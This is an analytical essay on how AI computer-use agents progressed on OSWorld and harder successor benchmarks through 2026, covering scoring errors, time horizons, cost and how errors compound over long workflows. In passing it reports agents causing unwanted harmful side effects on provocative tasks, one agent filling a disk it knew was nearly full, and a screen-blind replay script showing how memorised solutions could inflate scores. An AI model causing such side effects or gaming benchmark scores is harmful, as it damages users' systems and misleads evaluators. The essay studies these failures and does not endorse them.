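Epoch AI's essay *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives three reasons why people were still writing emails in mid-2025, even though AI could by then complete about half of a set of software tasks that take a person an hour. Most emails take much less time than that.

Time horizons vary greatly between domains. The one-hour horizon applied to software, while OSWorld's two-minute tasks were still too hard for most agents at the time. An analysis based on chess would have given early 1990s computers horizons of hours or days.

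Most work also requires success more than half the time. The horizon fell from an hour at 50% reliability to about 15 minutes at 80%. The author's rough extrapolation to 99% put it below a minute, although METR had warned that it had too little data for estimates that extreme.

Real tasks are also connected to other tasks, which the author illustrates with emails from the past year. A language model could write a polite answer to a message about a possible job, but it wouldn't have information about whether the author wanted the job or was free to talk. It couldn't follow up on a project that two people had discussed in person, because it had no access to the conversation.

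None of these email problems comes from difficulty with clicking. The explanation doesn't rely on screen control staying weak, since the author expected OSWorld scores to pass 85% by the end of 2025, though that proved too optimistic. Sceptics can't assume that computer use is what holds back automation, because an agent with perfect control of the mouse would still lack the information to decide whether to take the job. An API to the author's inbox wouldn't provide that information either, so their opponents can't assume that code is enough.

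### How far the gap should move a forecast

The gap between computer use and coding is evidence against short timelines only to the extent that the gap is more likely if timelines are long than if they are short. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a forecaster begins with a 40% belief in short timelines. She thinks that a gap like the one in 2025 had a probability of 0.5 if timelines are short and 0.8 if they are long. Having seen the gap, she should compare the two ways it could have come about:

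$$\frac{0.4\times0.5}{0.4\times0.5+0.6\times0.8}=\frac{0.20}{0.68}\approx0.29$$

Her belief falls from 40% to about 29%. With other probabilities, the same observation has a very different effect.

| Probability of the gap if timelines are short | Probability if timelines are long | Belief in short timelines afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 38% |

People disagree about the first column largely because they mean different things by short timelines. If they mean that AI will do most remote jobs by 2028, agents that couldn't fill a shopping cart in mid-2025 were a bad sign, and 0.2 or 0.5 seems reasonable. If they mean that AI will automate AI research, unreliable shopping agents are roughly what one would expect, and 0.75 is easier to defend.

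*AI 2027* predicted such a contrast, which is some evidence for the higher figure. The evidence is limited because Operator was already on sale when the forecast was published, and its weaknesses were known. *AI 2027* also predicted higher OSWorld scores than agents had reached by that summer, so it somewhat underestimated the size of the gap. Anyone giving the gap a probability therefore needs to specify how large a gap they mean.

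The numbers a forecaster picks also determine what she should have concluded had there been no gap. With 0.5 and 0.8, competent computer use in 2025 would have raised her belief from 40% to about 63%. With 0.75 and 0.8, her belief would have risen only to about 45%. If she thought the failures of 2025 were weak evidence about short timelines, she would have had little reason to treat success as strong evidence for them.

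## How far the gap closed in 2026

Computer-use agents passed the human score on OSWorld in the winter of 2025–26, and by August 2026 the best model completed 86% of the tasks. A much harder successor came out in June 2026, and by November no agent on its leaderboard had completed half the tasks.

The three readings of the 2025 failures imply different things about these results. If agents improve only where answers are easy to check, they should do well on tasks like those they practised and much worse on others. If computer use was simply two years behind, it should have kept improving about as fast as coding. If short timelines don't depend on screen control, agents could get much better at it without bringing automated AI research much closer.

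### Past the students' score

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the scores confirmed by the benchmark's maintainers. Agent S3 was the first to exceed the students' 72.36%, reaching 72.6% on December 11, 2025, with its best-of-ten method. Single attempts first exceeded the students' score in February 2026. On March 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.4, which scored 75%, and Future Humanism (2026), a technology site, called it the first general-purpose model above the human level.

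| Date on the board | Agent | Score | Attempts per task | Code tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 28, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% | One | No |
| December 11, 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.0% | One | Yes |
| December 11, 2025 | Agent S3 with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | Best of ten | Yes |
| February 25, 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | One | Yes |
| April 20, 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | One | No |
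| April 20, 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | One | No |
| July 25, 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | One | Yes |
| August 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | One | No |

*AI 2027* predicted a score of 80% for early 2026. Holo3 passed that score in April, so agents mostly caught up with the scenario after falling behind it in 2025.

The first and last rows are unusually comparable because both models were tested on the revised version, using only screenshots, with no code tool and a limit of 100 steps. The rise from 41.4% to 86.0% is a gain of 2.16 in log-odds over 12 months, or 0.18 a month. That is slightly faster than the 0.14 or 0.15 a month of the earlier period, so progress didn't slow as the scores got higher.

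The gap between computer use and coding narrowed in percentage points but not in log-odds. In October 2024, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified and completed 22% of OSWorld, a difference of 27 points. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% and 85.0%, a difference of 10 points, according to developers' figures collected by R&D World (2026). In log-odds, both scores rose by about 3.0 over those 20 months, and the difference between them stayed at about 1.2. This is what one would expect if computer use trailed coding by a constant lag.

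This comparison is rough. OSWorld changed in between, the step limit rose from 50 to 100, and models may have memorized some of the SWE-bench fixes. Scores on both tests are now close to the maximum, where a few broken tasks can change the log-odds a lot.

### What a score of 86% means

OSWorld seems to have stopped distinguishing between the strongest models. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on it. Its successor, Opus 5, scored 83.4%, although it did far better on the harder benchmark. Part of the reason is probably that many of the tasks the models still fail are faulty.

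Epoch AI judged about 10% of OSWorld's tasks to have serious errors. One asks for an average price, but the stored answer is 24.93 and the correct one is 25.27. Another asks for rental cars "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", but the script rejects any search not set to noon on both days. A third refers to the "IMDB Top 30 list", which the reviewers couldn't identify. Some errors work in the agent's favour, so an agent can score above 90%, and the top agent already has.

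Many other tasks are ambiguous without being broken. One instruction is to "align" the first text box on a slide to the right. This could mean moving the box, the text inside it or, on two of the slides, the group the box belongs to. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether anyone could fairly guess the intended answer. Guessing well is useful because people often give assistants vague instructions, but it is a different skill from operating the software. A model may have beaten the students partly by guessing better.

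Between the July 2025 revision and Epoch AI's review, the maintainers changed about another 10% of the test's instructions. About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. The script for one hotel search looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page, so a redesign of the site could make the task impossible. The students' 72.36% comes from the original 2024 tasks, so even the comparison with people is inexact.

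*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) examined 150 attempts that scripts in five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models judged each attempt from its screenshots, actions and reasoning. Two groups of people then independently judged 104 of the attempts, including every one on which the models disagreed. The scripts had wrongly failed the agent in 15.3% of the 150 attempts (95% confidence interval about 10% to 22%).

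The figure for OSWorld was 17.5%, or 10 of 57 attempts. In eight of them, the agent had found a valid solution that the script didn't recognise. In the other two, the task was broken; one required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery.

If that rate held for the 14% of tasks Fable 5 failed, its score would rise by about two and a half points. The true correction could be larger, because a strong agent completes most of the sound tasks, so its remaining failures are more likely to be due to errors in the test. But Dong and colleagues checked only failures, and lenient scripts like the one for zooming out also produce false successes. Their audit therefore can't show whether the overall score is too high or too low.

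### A script that never looks at the screen

Researchers at Meta found a more basic weakness. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded a frontier model's successful attempts at OSWorld tasks and wrote a small script that repeated the same clicks and keystrokes without any input from the screen. The script scored 71.1%, compared with the model's 70.6%.

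The script works because an OSWorld task starts from the same state each time. Suppose a model solves a task 30% of the time. In ten attempts, it will succeed at least once with probability $1-0.7^{10}$, or about 97%, and a script can then repeat that success every time. If the researchers record $k$ attempts at each task, the script's expected score is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

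This shows that exposure to recorded solutions during training could raise a model's OSWorld score without making it better at reading a screen, and that the benchmark can't be used to detect whether a model has memorised it. It doesn't show that any commercial model has done so.

D'Oro and colleagues also built a test that makes replay useless, with 15 simulated phone apps whose contents, appearance and opening screen vary between attempts. The script's score fell to 6.9% on this test, while the model scored 45.7%, so the model had an ability that the script lacked. The fall from 70.6% to 45.7% doesn't measure how much of the model's OSWorld score came from familiarity, because the tasks and devices also differ.

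They also criticize how error margins are reported. Developers usually report one run, and if they give a confidence interval, they tend to treat the tasks as independent. Tasks in the same program share menus and conventions, so an agent that misunderstands the program fails several together, which makes the true uncertainty larger. Even if the tasks were independent, a score of 86% on 361 tasks would have a margin of about 3.6 points either way. Chance could easily explain Fable 5's lead of 2.6 points over Opus 5, but not the rise from 41.4%.

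### Work that takes an hour or more

*OSWORLD 2.0*, a benchmark of 108 long workflows, came from the same University of Hong Kong laboratory as the original OSWorld. Its tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times the original's median. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original. In one task the agent fills in a visa form for a visiting student, and others involve video editing, scientific software or an insurance claim.

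The designers tried to reproduce some of what makes office work awkward. They host 31 imitation websites themselves, including email, banking and team chat, so that the pages don't change between tests. They fill the accounts with records whose names, dates and amounts agree. In some tasks, an email or chat message arrives partway through and changes what the agent should do. In others, information the agent needs is missing, so it has to ask a simulated user, a program that answers only from a fixed set of facts.

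An average of 27 checks score the final state of each task. Most are scripts, but a language model judges things like whether an email suits its context, and its judgments account for 11.5% of the total score. Two people complete each task to confirm that it is possible. The designers also look for loopholes, such as a checker that inspects only the stops on a walking route and would therefore accept a driving route.

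In the first results, Claude Opus 4.8 passed every check on 20.6% of the tasks, a quarter of its score on the original benchmark, and GPT-5.5 did so on 13.0%. According to the paper, the agents handled individual clicks and commands well but lost track of the task as a whole.

Scores then rose quickly. By November, Claude Opus 5 had a score of 44.33% on the *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard, hosted by the data company Snorkel AI. That model was already on the older benchmark's leaderboard on August 1, so most of the gain came within about two months of the first results.

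The size of the gain is uncertain because the leaderboard lists two scores for Opus 5 at maximum effort, 44.33% and 31.43%, and doesn't explain the difference. Steel.dev, which annotates results from many sources, attributes the lower score to Snorkel's own run. The higher score can't come from a single run over all 108 tasks, since 47 successes would give 43.52% and 48 would give 44.44%. It may be an average of several runs, or it may leave out some tasks. For instance, 43 successes in 97 tasks would give 44.33%, but if the agent had failed the other 11, its score on the full set would be just under 40%.

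Either figure is a large improvement on 20.6%. With only 108 tasks, the margin of sampling error on 44.33% is more than nine points each way, so the lower entry is less clearly above the June result than the higher one is.

### Why a partial score of 78% is not a success rate

Several companies announced scores above 70% on the new benchmark, but these are partial scores. As Epoch AI explains, a partial score is the average fraction of checks passed per task, so an agent can score highly while completing few tasks.

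| Agent | Completed in full | Partial score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's makers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Simular's Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
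| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, on the tasks that work offline |

Simular's agent shows the difference best, with a partial score of 73.0% but fewer than three in ten tasks completed. On the tasks it didn't finish, it still passed about 62% of the checks on average. Partial credit has some value to developers because it separates an agent that nearly finished from one that did nothing. Its value to users depends on what went wrong. They can easily correct a document with one bad heading, but an expense claim with the wrong amount may be worse than no claim.

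The partial scores aren't fully comparable with one another either. Steel.dev warns that the benchmark has two releases, from June 24 and August 8, with different tasks and grading. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 72.6% on a subset that needs no internet access and notes that Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for Fable 5.1.

The new grading may explain Fable 5.1's lead. Anthropic had earlier reported partial scores of 70.6% for Opus 5 and 66.1% for Fable 5. In the Fable 5.1 release table, as copied by the website Tabbit, those models' scores are 75.4% and 72.9%. If the new grading caused these rises of about five and seven points, Fable 5.1 would have scored between 71% and 73% under the old grading, level with Astra.

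Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 also has two different scores. Meta reported that the model completed 32.0% of the tasks, while Snorkel's board lists 39.25%. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the original official board was not updated between June 25 and early September, so these later results came out through several channels with different rules.

The November copy of the leaderboard has no entry for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports results on professional work but none on OSWorld. The best current score may therefore be higher than 44%.

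### Phones, Macs and browsers

Nearly all of these results come from Linux desktops. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that covers Linux, Windows, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. It has 48 tasks for each of the six platforms and 12 that combine a desktop with an Android phone. Agents work from screenshots alone, and scripts check the final state.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best agent, averaging 68.5% across platforms, while people averaged 77.3%. The gap varied widely by platform. On Linux, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all beat the human score. On macOS the best agent scored 54.2% and people about 80%. On iOS the best agent scored 41.7% and people about 75%.

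This is the best evidence so far for the sceptics' claim that agents' skills carry over poorly between systems. A person who can manage a calendar on a Linux desktop can usually manage one on a phone. Agents have probably had far more practice on Linux, because developers can run thousands of copies in any data centre, whereas macOS and iOS tasks need Apple hardware. Differences in the software that carries out the agent's taps and clicks on each system might also explain part of the gap.

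The same benchmark contains evidence on the other side. Agents' skills seem to carry over in part to software they have not practised on. The researchers wrote 18 new applications, including a shop, a bank and a ride-hailing service, and 180 of the 300 tasks use them. No agent could have practised on these exact programs, though they resemble familiar ones. An overall score of 68.5% would be hard to reach if agents could operate only programs they had trained on. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which adding training data from a second operating system improved performance on the first, but an agent trained on only one system did worse on the other than an agent trained on it directly.

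People need an average of 68 steps to complete the tasks that Shen and colleagues describe as long, but finish in 201 seconds. Measured by human time, the tasks are therefore closer to those in the first OSWorld than to those in the second.

Browser agents have improved too, mostly on tests that had little room left for improvement. gentic.news, a site that tracks AI agents, put the best agent on WebVoyager at 97.1% in June 2026, compared with 87.0% for Operator in January 2025. D'Oro and colleagues rate that benchmark as realistic but fault it on all their other criteria, including reliable verification and protection from changes to the live sites. The older browser tests also contain many scoring errors. The audit by Dong and colleagues found that WebArena had wrongly failed 5 of 23 attempts, including one in which the agent had correctly listed the five posts that each recommended a single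 book. AssistantBench, which uses the open web, had also failed 5 of 23 attempts through no fault of the agent, mostly because a search engine was down or a site required proof that the visitor was human.

### Rough time horizons

The table uses one typical task length for each benchmark and repeats the simple calculation that gave the best agents of mid-2025 a 50% time horizon of about 70 seconds.

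| Benchmark | Model | Score | Typical human time | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 112 seconds | 15 minutes |
| OS-Omni | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.5% | 201 seconds | 8 minutes |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 1.6 hours | 20 minutes |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 1.6 hours | 39 minutes |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 1.6 hours | 74 minutes |

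Doubling every four months from those 70 seconds gives about 11 minutes in August 2026 and 19 minutes in November. Some of the new estimates are above that trend and others are below it.

The horizons in the table are estimates rather than measurements. The newest model has the shortest horizon, which would make no sense if the horizon depended only on the model. Measuring a horizon would require results for individual tasks of widely varying lengths, with the same kind of people timed on all of them. The first OSWorld timed students who were new to the programs, and the second estimates how long a skilled user would take. The slope is also a guess. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that tasks people find easy often remain hard for agents, so human time may predict agents' success less well on computer-use tasks than on software tasks.

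The estimates still put some limits on the lag. Software horizons were around an hour in mid-2025. If the 74-minute estimate is right, computer use reached that level a little over a year later. If the 8-minute estimate for November 2026 is right, and software horizons had been doubling every four months, the lag is a little over two years. The claim that computer use was about two years behind has held up reasonably well, and nothing in this range suggests that the lag was growing.

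### Cost, time and reliability

Evidence about ordinary use is much more limited than evidence from benchmarks, and most of it comes from companies selling agents. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promoted the model for its ability to use a person's computer. OpenAI's page lists handling online forms, customer records and calendars among the chores the model can take over, and includes praise from customers OpenAI chose. The page doesn't include any information on how often users accept the finished work.

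Agents have at least become fast enough to be useful. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, and GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75. A skilled person takes a median of 96 minutes per task on the full set. In Lee's grocery trial of June 2025, the agent took at least seven times as long as he did.

Cost has also fallen. On the *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard, an attempt by Claude Opus 4.7 costs $35.80 and succeeds 13.9% of the time, or about $258 per completed task. Simular reports that its agent costs $15.70 per attempt and succeeds 28.25% of the time, or about $56 per completed task. An employer might pay roughly that much for an hour and a half of office work.

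But dividing cost by success rate assumes that the user knows which attempts succeeded. If checking a result takes 20 minutes, then at a success rate of 28.25% the user spends about 71 minutes checking for each completed task, which is not much less than doing the task. At 44.33%, it is 45 minutes. Reliability therefore matters more than price at present, and a partial score helps little because the user still has to find the checks that failed.

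Two results from OpenAI bear directly on reliability. On computer tasks chosen to provoke harm or other unwanted side effects, GPT-6.2 Astra caused them in 2.4% of cases, compared with 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. IBTimes UK also relays OpenAI's claim that Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. This would matter more than average accuracy to someone who depends on the answers.

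Better computer use has not so far led to automated AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 lists computer use among the model's largest gains, but says the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". This is one company's assessment of its own model, but it fits the view that something other than computer use is the main obstacle to automating AI research. The evidence would be stronger if computer use were solved, but Fable 5.1 still left more than half of the long workflows unfinished.

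### The tax return

By late November, about a month before Douglas and Bricken expected a reliable tax agent, no developer or independent tester appears to have published an example of an agent doing a small firm's taxes from start to finish.

Some parts of the job are within reach. OpenAI says Astra asks questions when the answer could change the result, keeps working on whatever doesn't depend on the reply, and waits before consequential decisions, much as the imagined tax agent would.

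Models score low on the benchmarks closest to the whole job. MBABench 2.0 has 101 expert-written tasks that involve building financial models in spreadsheets. The best result on Snorkel's site is 15.8%, by GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The same model scored 7.9% in ChatGPT, so changing the scaffold doubled the score. On SnorkelFinance 2.0, which requires agents to gather evidence, analyse it and follow compliance rules, the best model passes 25.1% of tasks. Neither benchmark tests tax preparation, and the models may fail through weak accounting as much as through weak computer use, but preparing a tax return requires both skills.

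Patel therefore looks likely to win his bet against the 2026 date. His own forecast, which gives even odds by 2028, remains open. Agents now complete long workflows 30% to 45% of the time, but these workflows take a person about 1.6 hours, roughly a twenty-fifth of the week of work he had in mind.

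## Whether small errors add up over long tasks

Claude Opus 4.8 completed more than four in five of the short OSWorld tasks but only about one in five of the long workflows in *OSWORLD 2.0*. One explanation is that small errors accumulate. An agent may get almost every click and command right and still fail most long tasks, because it has hundreds of chances to go wrong in each one. If so, sceptics have good reason to discount success on short tasks, but a small gain in reliability on each step could also make agents able to complete long tasks quite suddenly.

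### The arithmetic

Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and one failed step ruins the task. The chance of getting through $n$ steps is then

$$P(n)=p^n$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 74% of 30-step tasks. It completes only 4% of tasks with 318 steps, the average number of tool calls that Claude Opus 4.7 made on the long workflows. To complete 95% of these 318-step tasks, it would need to get about 99.98% of its steps right, or make about one error in 6,200 steps.

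| Success per step | Success over 30 steps | Success over 318 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 4% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 86% | 20% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% | 693 |
| 99.98% | 99% | 94% | 3,465 |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small improvement on a test of single steps, but it makes the tasks the agent can complete ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) uses this point against the view that AI progress is slowing. Which side the formula supports therefore depends on the failure rate per step and how fast it is falling.

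### LeCun's tokens and Ord's half-life

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, applied the formula to text written by language models. They produce one token at a time, and each token may take the answer outside the set of correct ones. His slides, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, give the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct as $(1-e)^n$, where $e$ is the chance of error per token. The slides state that this assumes errors are independent. LeCun accepts that training can reduce $e$ but argues that it can't remove the problem.

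Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a similar idea to METR's software tasks, measuring length in human working time instead of steps. In his model, an agent faces a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of that working time. Its success rate therefore halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. This amount is the agent's half-life, and it equals METR's 50% time horizon. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

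The model also determines how much the horizon shrinks when a user demands more reliability:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}}=\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.32$$

The 80% horizon is thus about a third of the 50% horizon, because an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three stretches of work has a $0.8^3$, or 51%, chance of completing all three. METR had measured a ratio of about a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%. If they double every four months, the gap would be about two years.

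Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that a long task fails if any one part of it fails, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better at correcting their own mistakes, though Ord notes that averaging over people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

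### Errors that agents can repair

An agent that opens the wrong menu can close it and try again. Only the errors it doesn't fix count towards failure, so the failure rate in the formula can be far lower than the rate at which the agent makes mistakes.

One critic of LeCun, a commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can notice and correct a wrong answer, so the chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but treats it as an empirical question whether errors are independent and impossible to correct in a trained system that has something to check its work.

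Token counts allow a rough check of LeCun's version of the argument. Opus 4.8 wrote about 224,000 tokens per workflow in its best setting. If even one token in 10,000 were a fatal error, its chance of completing a workflow would be less than one in a billion. To complete a fifth of the workflows, it must make a fatal error no more than about once every 140,000 tokens.

A newer benchmark, *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), shows something similar for actions. It splits 305 desktop tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals, which the agent has to complete in order, and uses a language model to judge every step. Claude Opus 4.8 took about 67 steps per task, and about 90% of its steps aimed at a feasible subgoal made progress. If each unproductive step had ended the attempt, the agent would have completed fewer than one task in a thousand, but it completed 77.7%. An unproductive step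 therefore rarely ends a task. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5 spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions and still completed every subgoal. These results don't show how many real mistakes the agents repaired, because some of the unproductive steps were probably harmless checks and the judge was less accurate about progress than about completion.

Recovery is harder when an action has lasting effects, such as sending an email rather than opening a menu. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* task, an agent noticed that the machine had only about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. D'Oro and colleagues point out that a second attempt doesn't start afresh, because the failed one has already changed the programs it used.

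### A test with Claude Opus 4.8

The two OSWorld benchmarks allow a rough test of the formula. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the original, whose tasks take about 30 steps. If $p^{30}$ is 0.835, the agent makes an unrepaired error on about 0.6% of its steps. For the other benchmark, at 318 steps per task, the formula then predicts a success rate of about 15%, compared with the 20.6% of tasks that Opus 4.8 completed.

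This is close for such a simple formula, but the agreement depends on the step count. The 318 figure comes from Opus 4.7, which took one action at a time, while Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% in a setting that let it send several actions at once. *OSWORLD 2.0* also gives counts for Opus 4.8.

| Steps per workflow | Source of the step count | Predicted success | Opus 4.8's actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
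| 318 | Opus 4.7, one action at a time | 15% | 20.6% |
| 482 | Opus 4.8, several actions at once | 6% | 20.6% |
| 191 | Opus 4.8, one action at a time | 32% | 18.5% |

With Opus 4.8's own counts, the prediction is much too low in one setting and much too high in the other. The 30-step figure for the original tasks is also approximate and may not match what Opus 4.8 needed.

Faulty tasks in the original benchmark also affect the error estimate. If they cap legitimate scores at 90%, Opus 4.8 completed about 93% of the achievable tasks, and its unrepaired error rate falls from 0.6% to 0.25% per step. The formula then predicts a 45% success rate over 318 steps, more than twice the actual figure. In that case, the long workflows must also have harder steps.

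Results by task length within *OSWORLD 2.0* also fit the compounding explanation poorly. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. Success falls with length, as compounding predicts. But if an agent completed 22% of half-hour workflows and had a constant risk of failure per minute, it would complete about 5% of one-hour workflows and 0.2% of two-hour ones. About 70% of the benchmark takes a person more than an hour, so the agent would complete roughly 10% overall at most. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and Opus 4.7 between 13.9% and 18.2%. Length hurts these agents less than a constant risk implies, and something other than length makes them fail most of the short workflows.

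### Two agents that fit the same formula

The formula can fit well without explaining why the agent fails. On *OSWorld-Pro*, for example, Opus 4.8 completed 77.7% of whole tasks. If an agent can't begin a subgoal until it has completed the one before, that score implies that Opus 4.8 completes each subgoal it reaches about 97.3% of the time. At that rate, it would complete about 87% of all subgoals, counting those it never reached as failures, and it actually completed 86.7%. MiniMax M3, an open model, completed 28.9% of the tasks. The same calculation predicts that it would complete 54% of the subgoals, and it completed 52.5%.

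The two agents fail in different ways. M3 often clicked in the wrong place, for instance missing the button that closes a window, and only 39.0% of its clicks made progress, compared with 92.5% for Opus 4.8. Wang and colleagues report that the Claude and GPT-5.6 models rarely make such mistakes. Misclicking, the most common error of 2024, therefore persists in some weaker models but no longer explains most failures of the strongest ones. The strongest models still have some trouble with other mouse actions. Only 74.3% of Opus 4.8's drags and pointer movements made progress, up from 41.0% for Opus 4.7.

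GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74.8% of the tasks. By the formula, it should have completed about 85% of the subgoals, but it completed 93.1%. It may tend to fail near the end of a task, or it may continue after missing a subgoal.

### Falling risk or a mix of tasks

Ord's constant-hazard hypothesis ran into a similar problem, and he withdrew it in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a curve that allows the risk of failure to rise or fall during a task, and the best fit for every AI model showed the risk falling. With the typical fit, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete about 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. It would do worse on short tasks, and its 99% horizon, the length of task it completes 99% of the time, would be about 3 seconds instead of 52. Ord calls these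 99% horizons deeply uncertain, because curves that fit the data about equally well give very different values.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curves as a risk of failure that falls during each task. The curves therefore can't establish that an agent which gets through the early part of a task will probably finish it, as a falling risk would suggest. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 0.1% risk of failure per step and the other half carry 5%, and neither risk changes during the task. The agent completes 59% of 30-step tasks. Under a single constant risk, doubling the length would square this to 35%, but the agent actually completes 49% of 60-step tasks, almost all of them easy ones. The risk seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

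Zhao solves this by running each task more than once. If the risk of failure is the same at every step, completing a 30-step task twice is as likely as completing a 60-step task of the same kind once, since both take 60 successful steps. If completing the shorter task twice is more likely, the risk must be rising as the task goes on.

In METR's data, Zhao finds no evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in the older of two datasets, the risk seems to rise, as it would if early mistakes made later ones more likely. In the newer dataset, this result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people on. The result also depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and a rising risk may only mean that long tasks are harder per minute. Researchers could settle this by giving agents versions of the same task at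 several lengths, but METR's data don't include such versions.

### How agents fail on long workflows

*OSWORLD 2.0* gives more direct evidence about causes, because the researchers read through the agents' attempts and looked for how the agents lost track of their tasks.

Some agents dropped stated requirements, such as a file format or a naming rule. Others missed updates. In a purchase-order task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading another request, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents kept following the old rules. In the visa task, weaker agents submitted an incomplete form instead of asking the user for the missing financial documents.

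Agents also skipped checks. In the expense claim task, an agent could read the rules, compare the receipts with the bank charges, and still submit a report with wrong fields or missing attachments. Sometimes an agent noticed a problem and did nothing about it. Over hundreds of steps, agents forgot details they had found early, because they kept those details only in their running reasoning.

A missed message spoils the result whether the agent has 50 steps left or 300, and an agent that hasn't noticed it won't repair it. This differs from a slip that is equally likely at every step, but longer tasks tend to contain more requirements, so success still falls with length. Errors do add up in this sense, though the number of requirements may matter more than the number of clicks.

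The researchers also sorted the agents' activity into categories. Recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of the effort for every model, and about 5% for Opus 4.7. The agents in this analysis completed at most 14% of the workflows, so they left many mistakes unfixed, and the low share doesn't mean they had few to fix. This evidence is descriptive and comes from one run per model.

An experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that better checking would help. Their system divides a workflow into subtasks. After each one, a separate copy of the model inspects the computer without access to the first copy's reasoning, and only facts it confirms go into the record for the next subtask. On a subset of 34 workflows from *OSWORLD 2.0*, this raised Claude Opus 4.7's completion rate from 20.0% to 34.3%, a gain of about five workflows. The checking may not account for the whole gain, because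 the system also gives the model a fresh context for each subtask. The developers also tested their own system. Still, the model was the same in both cases, which suggests some of its failures came from errors it could have caught.

### The same task, run again

If agents failed mainly through random slips, they would often succeed at a task on one run and fail it on the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term "outcome consistency" for the opposite pattern, in which an agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task.

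Agents are more consistent than chance would make them, but less consistent than a user would want. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests how agents handle individual parts of an interface. GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks on each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time. If every task had had a 52.5% chance of success on each run, about half the outcomes would have changed. The outcome therefore depended mostly on the task, and on luck in a minority of cases.

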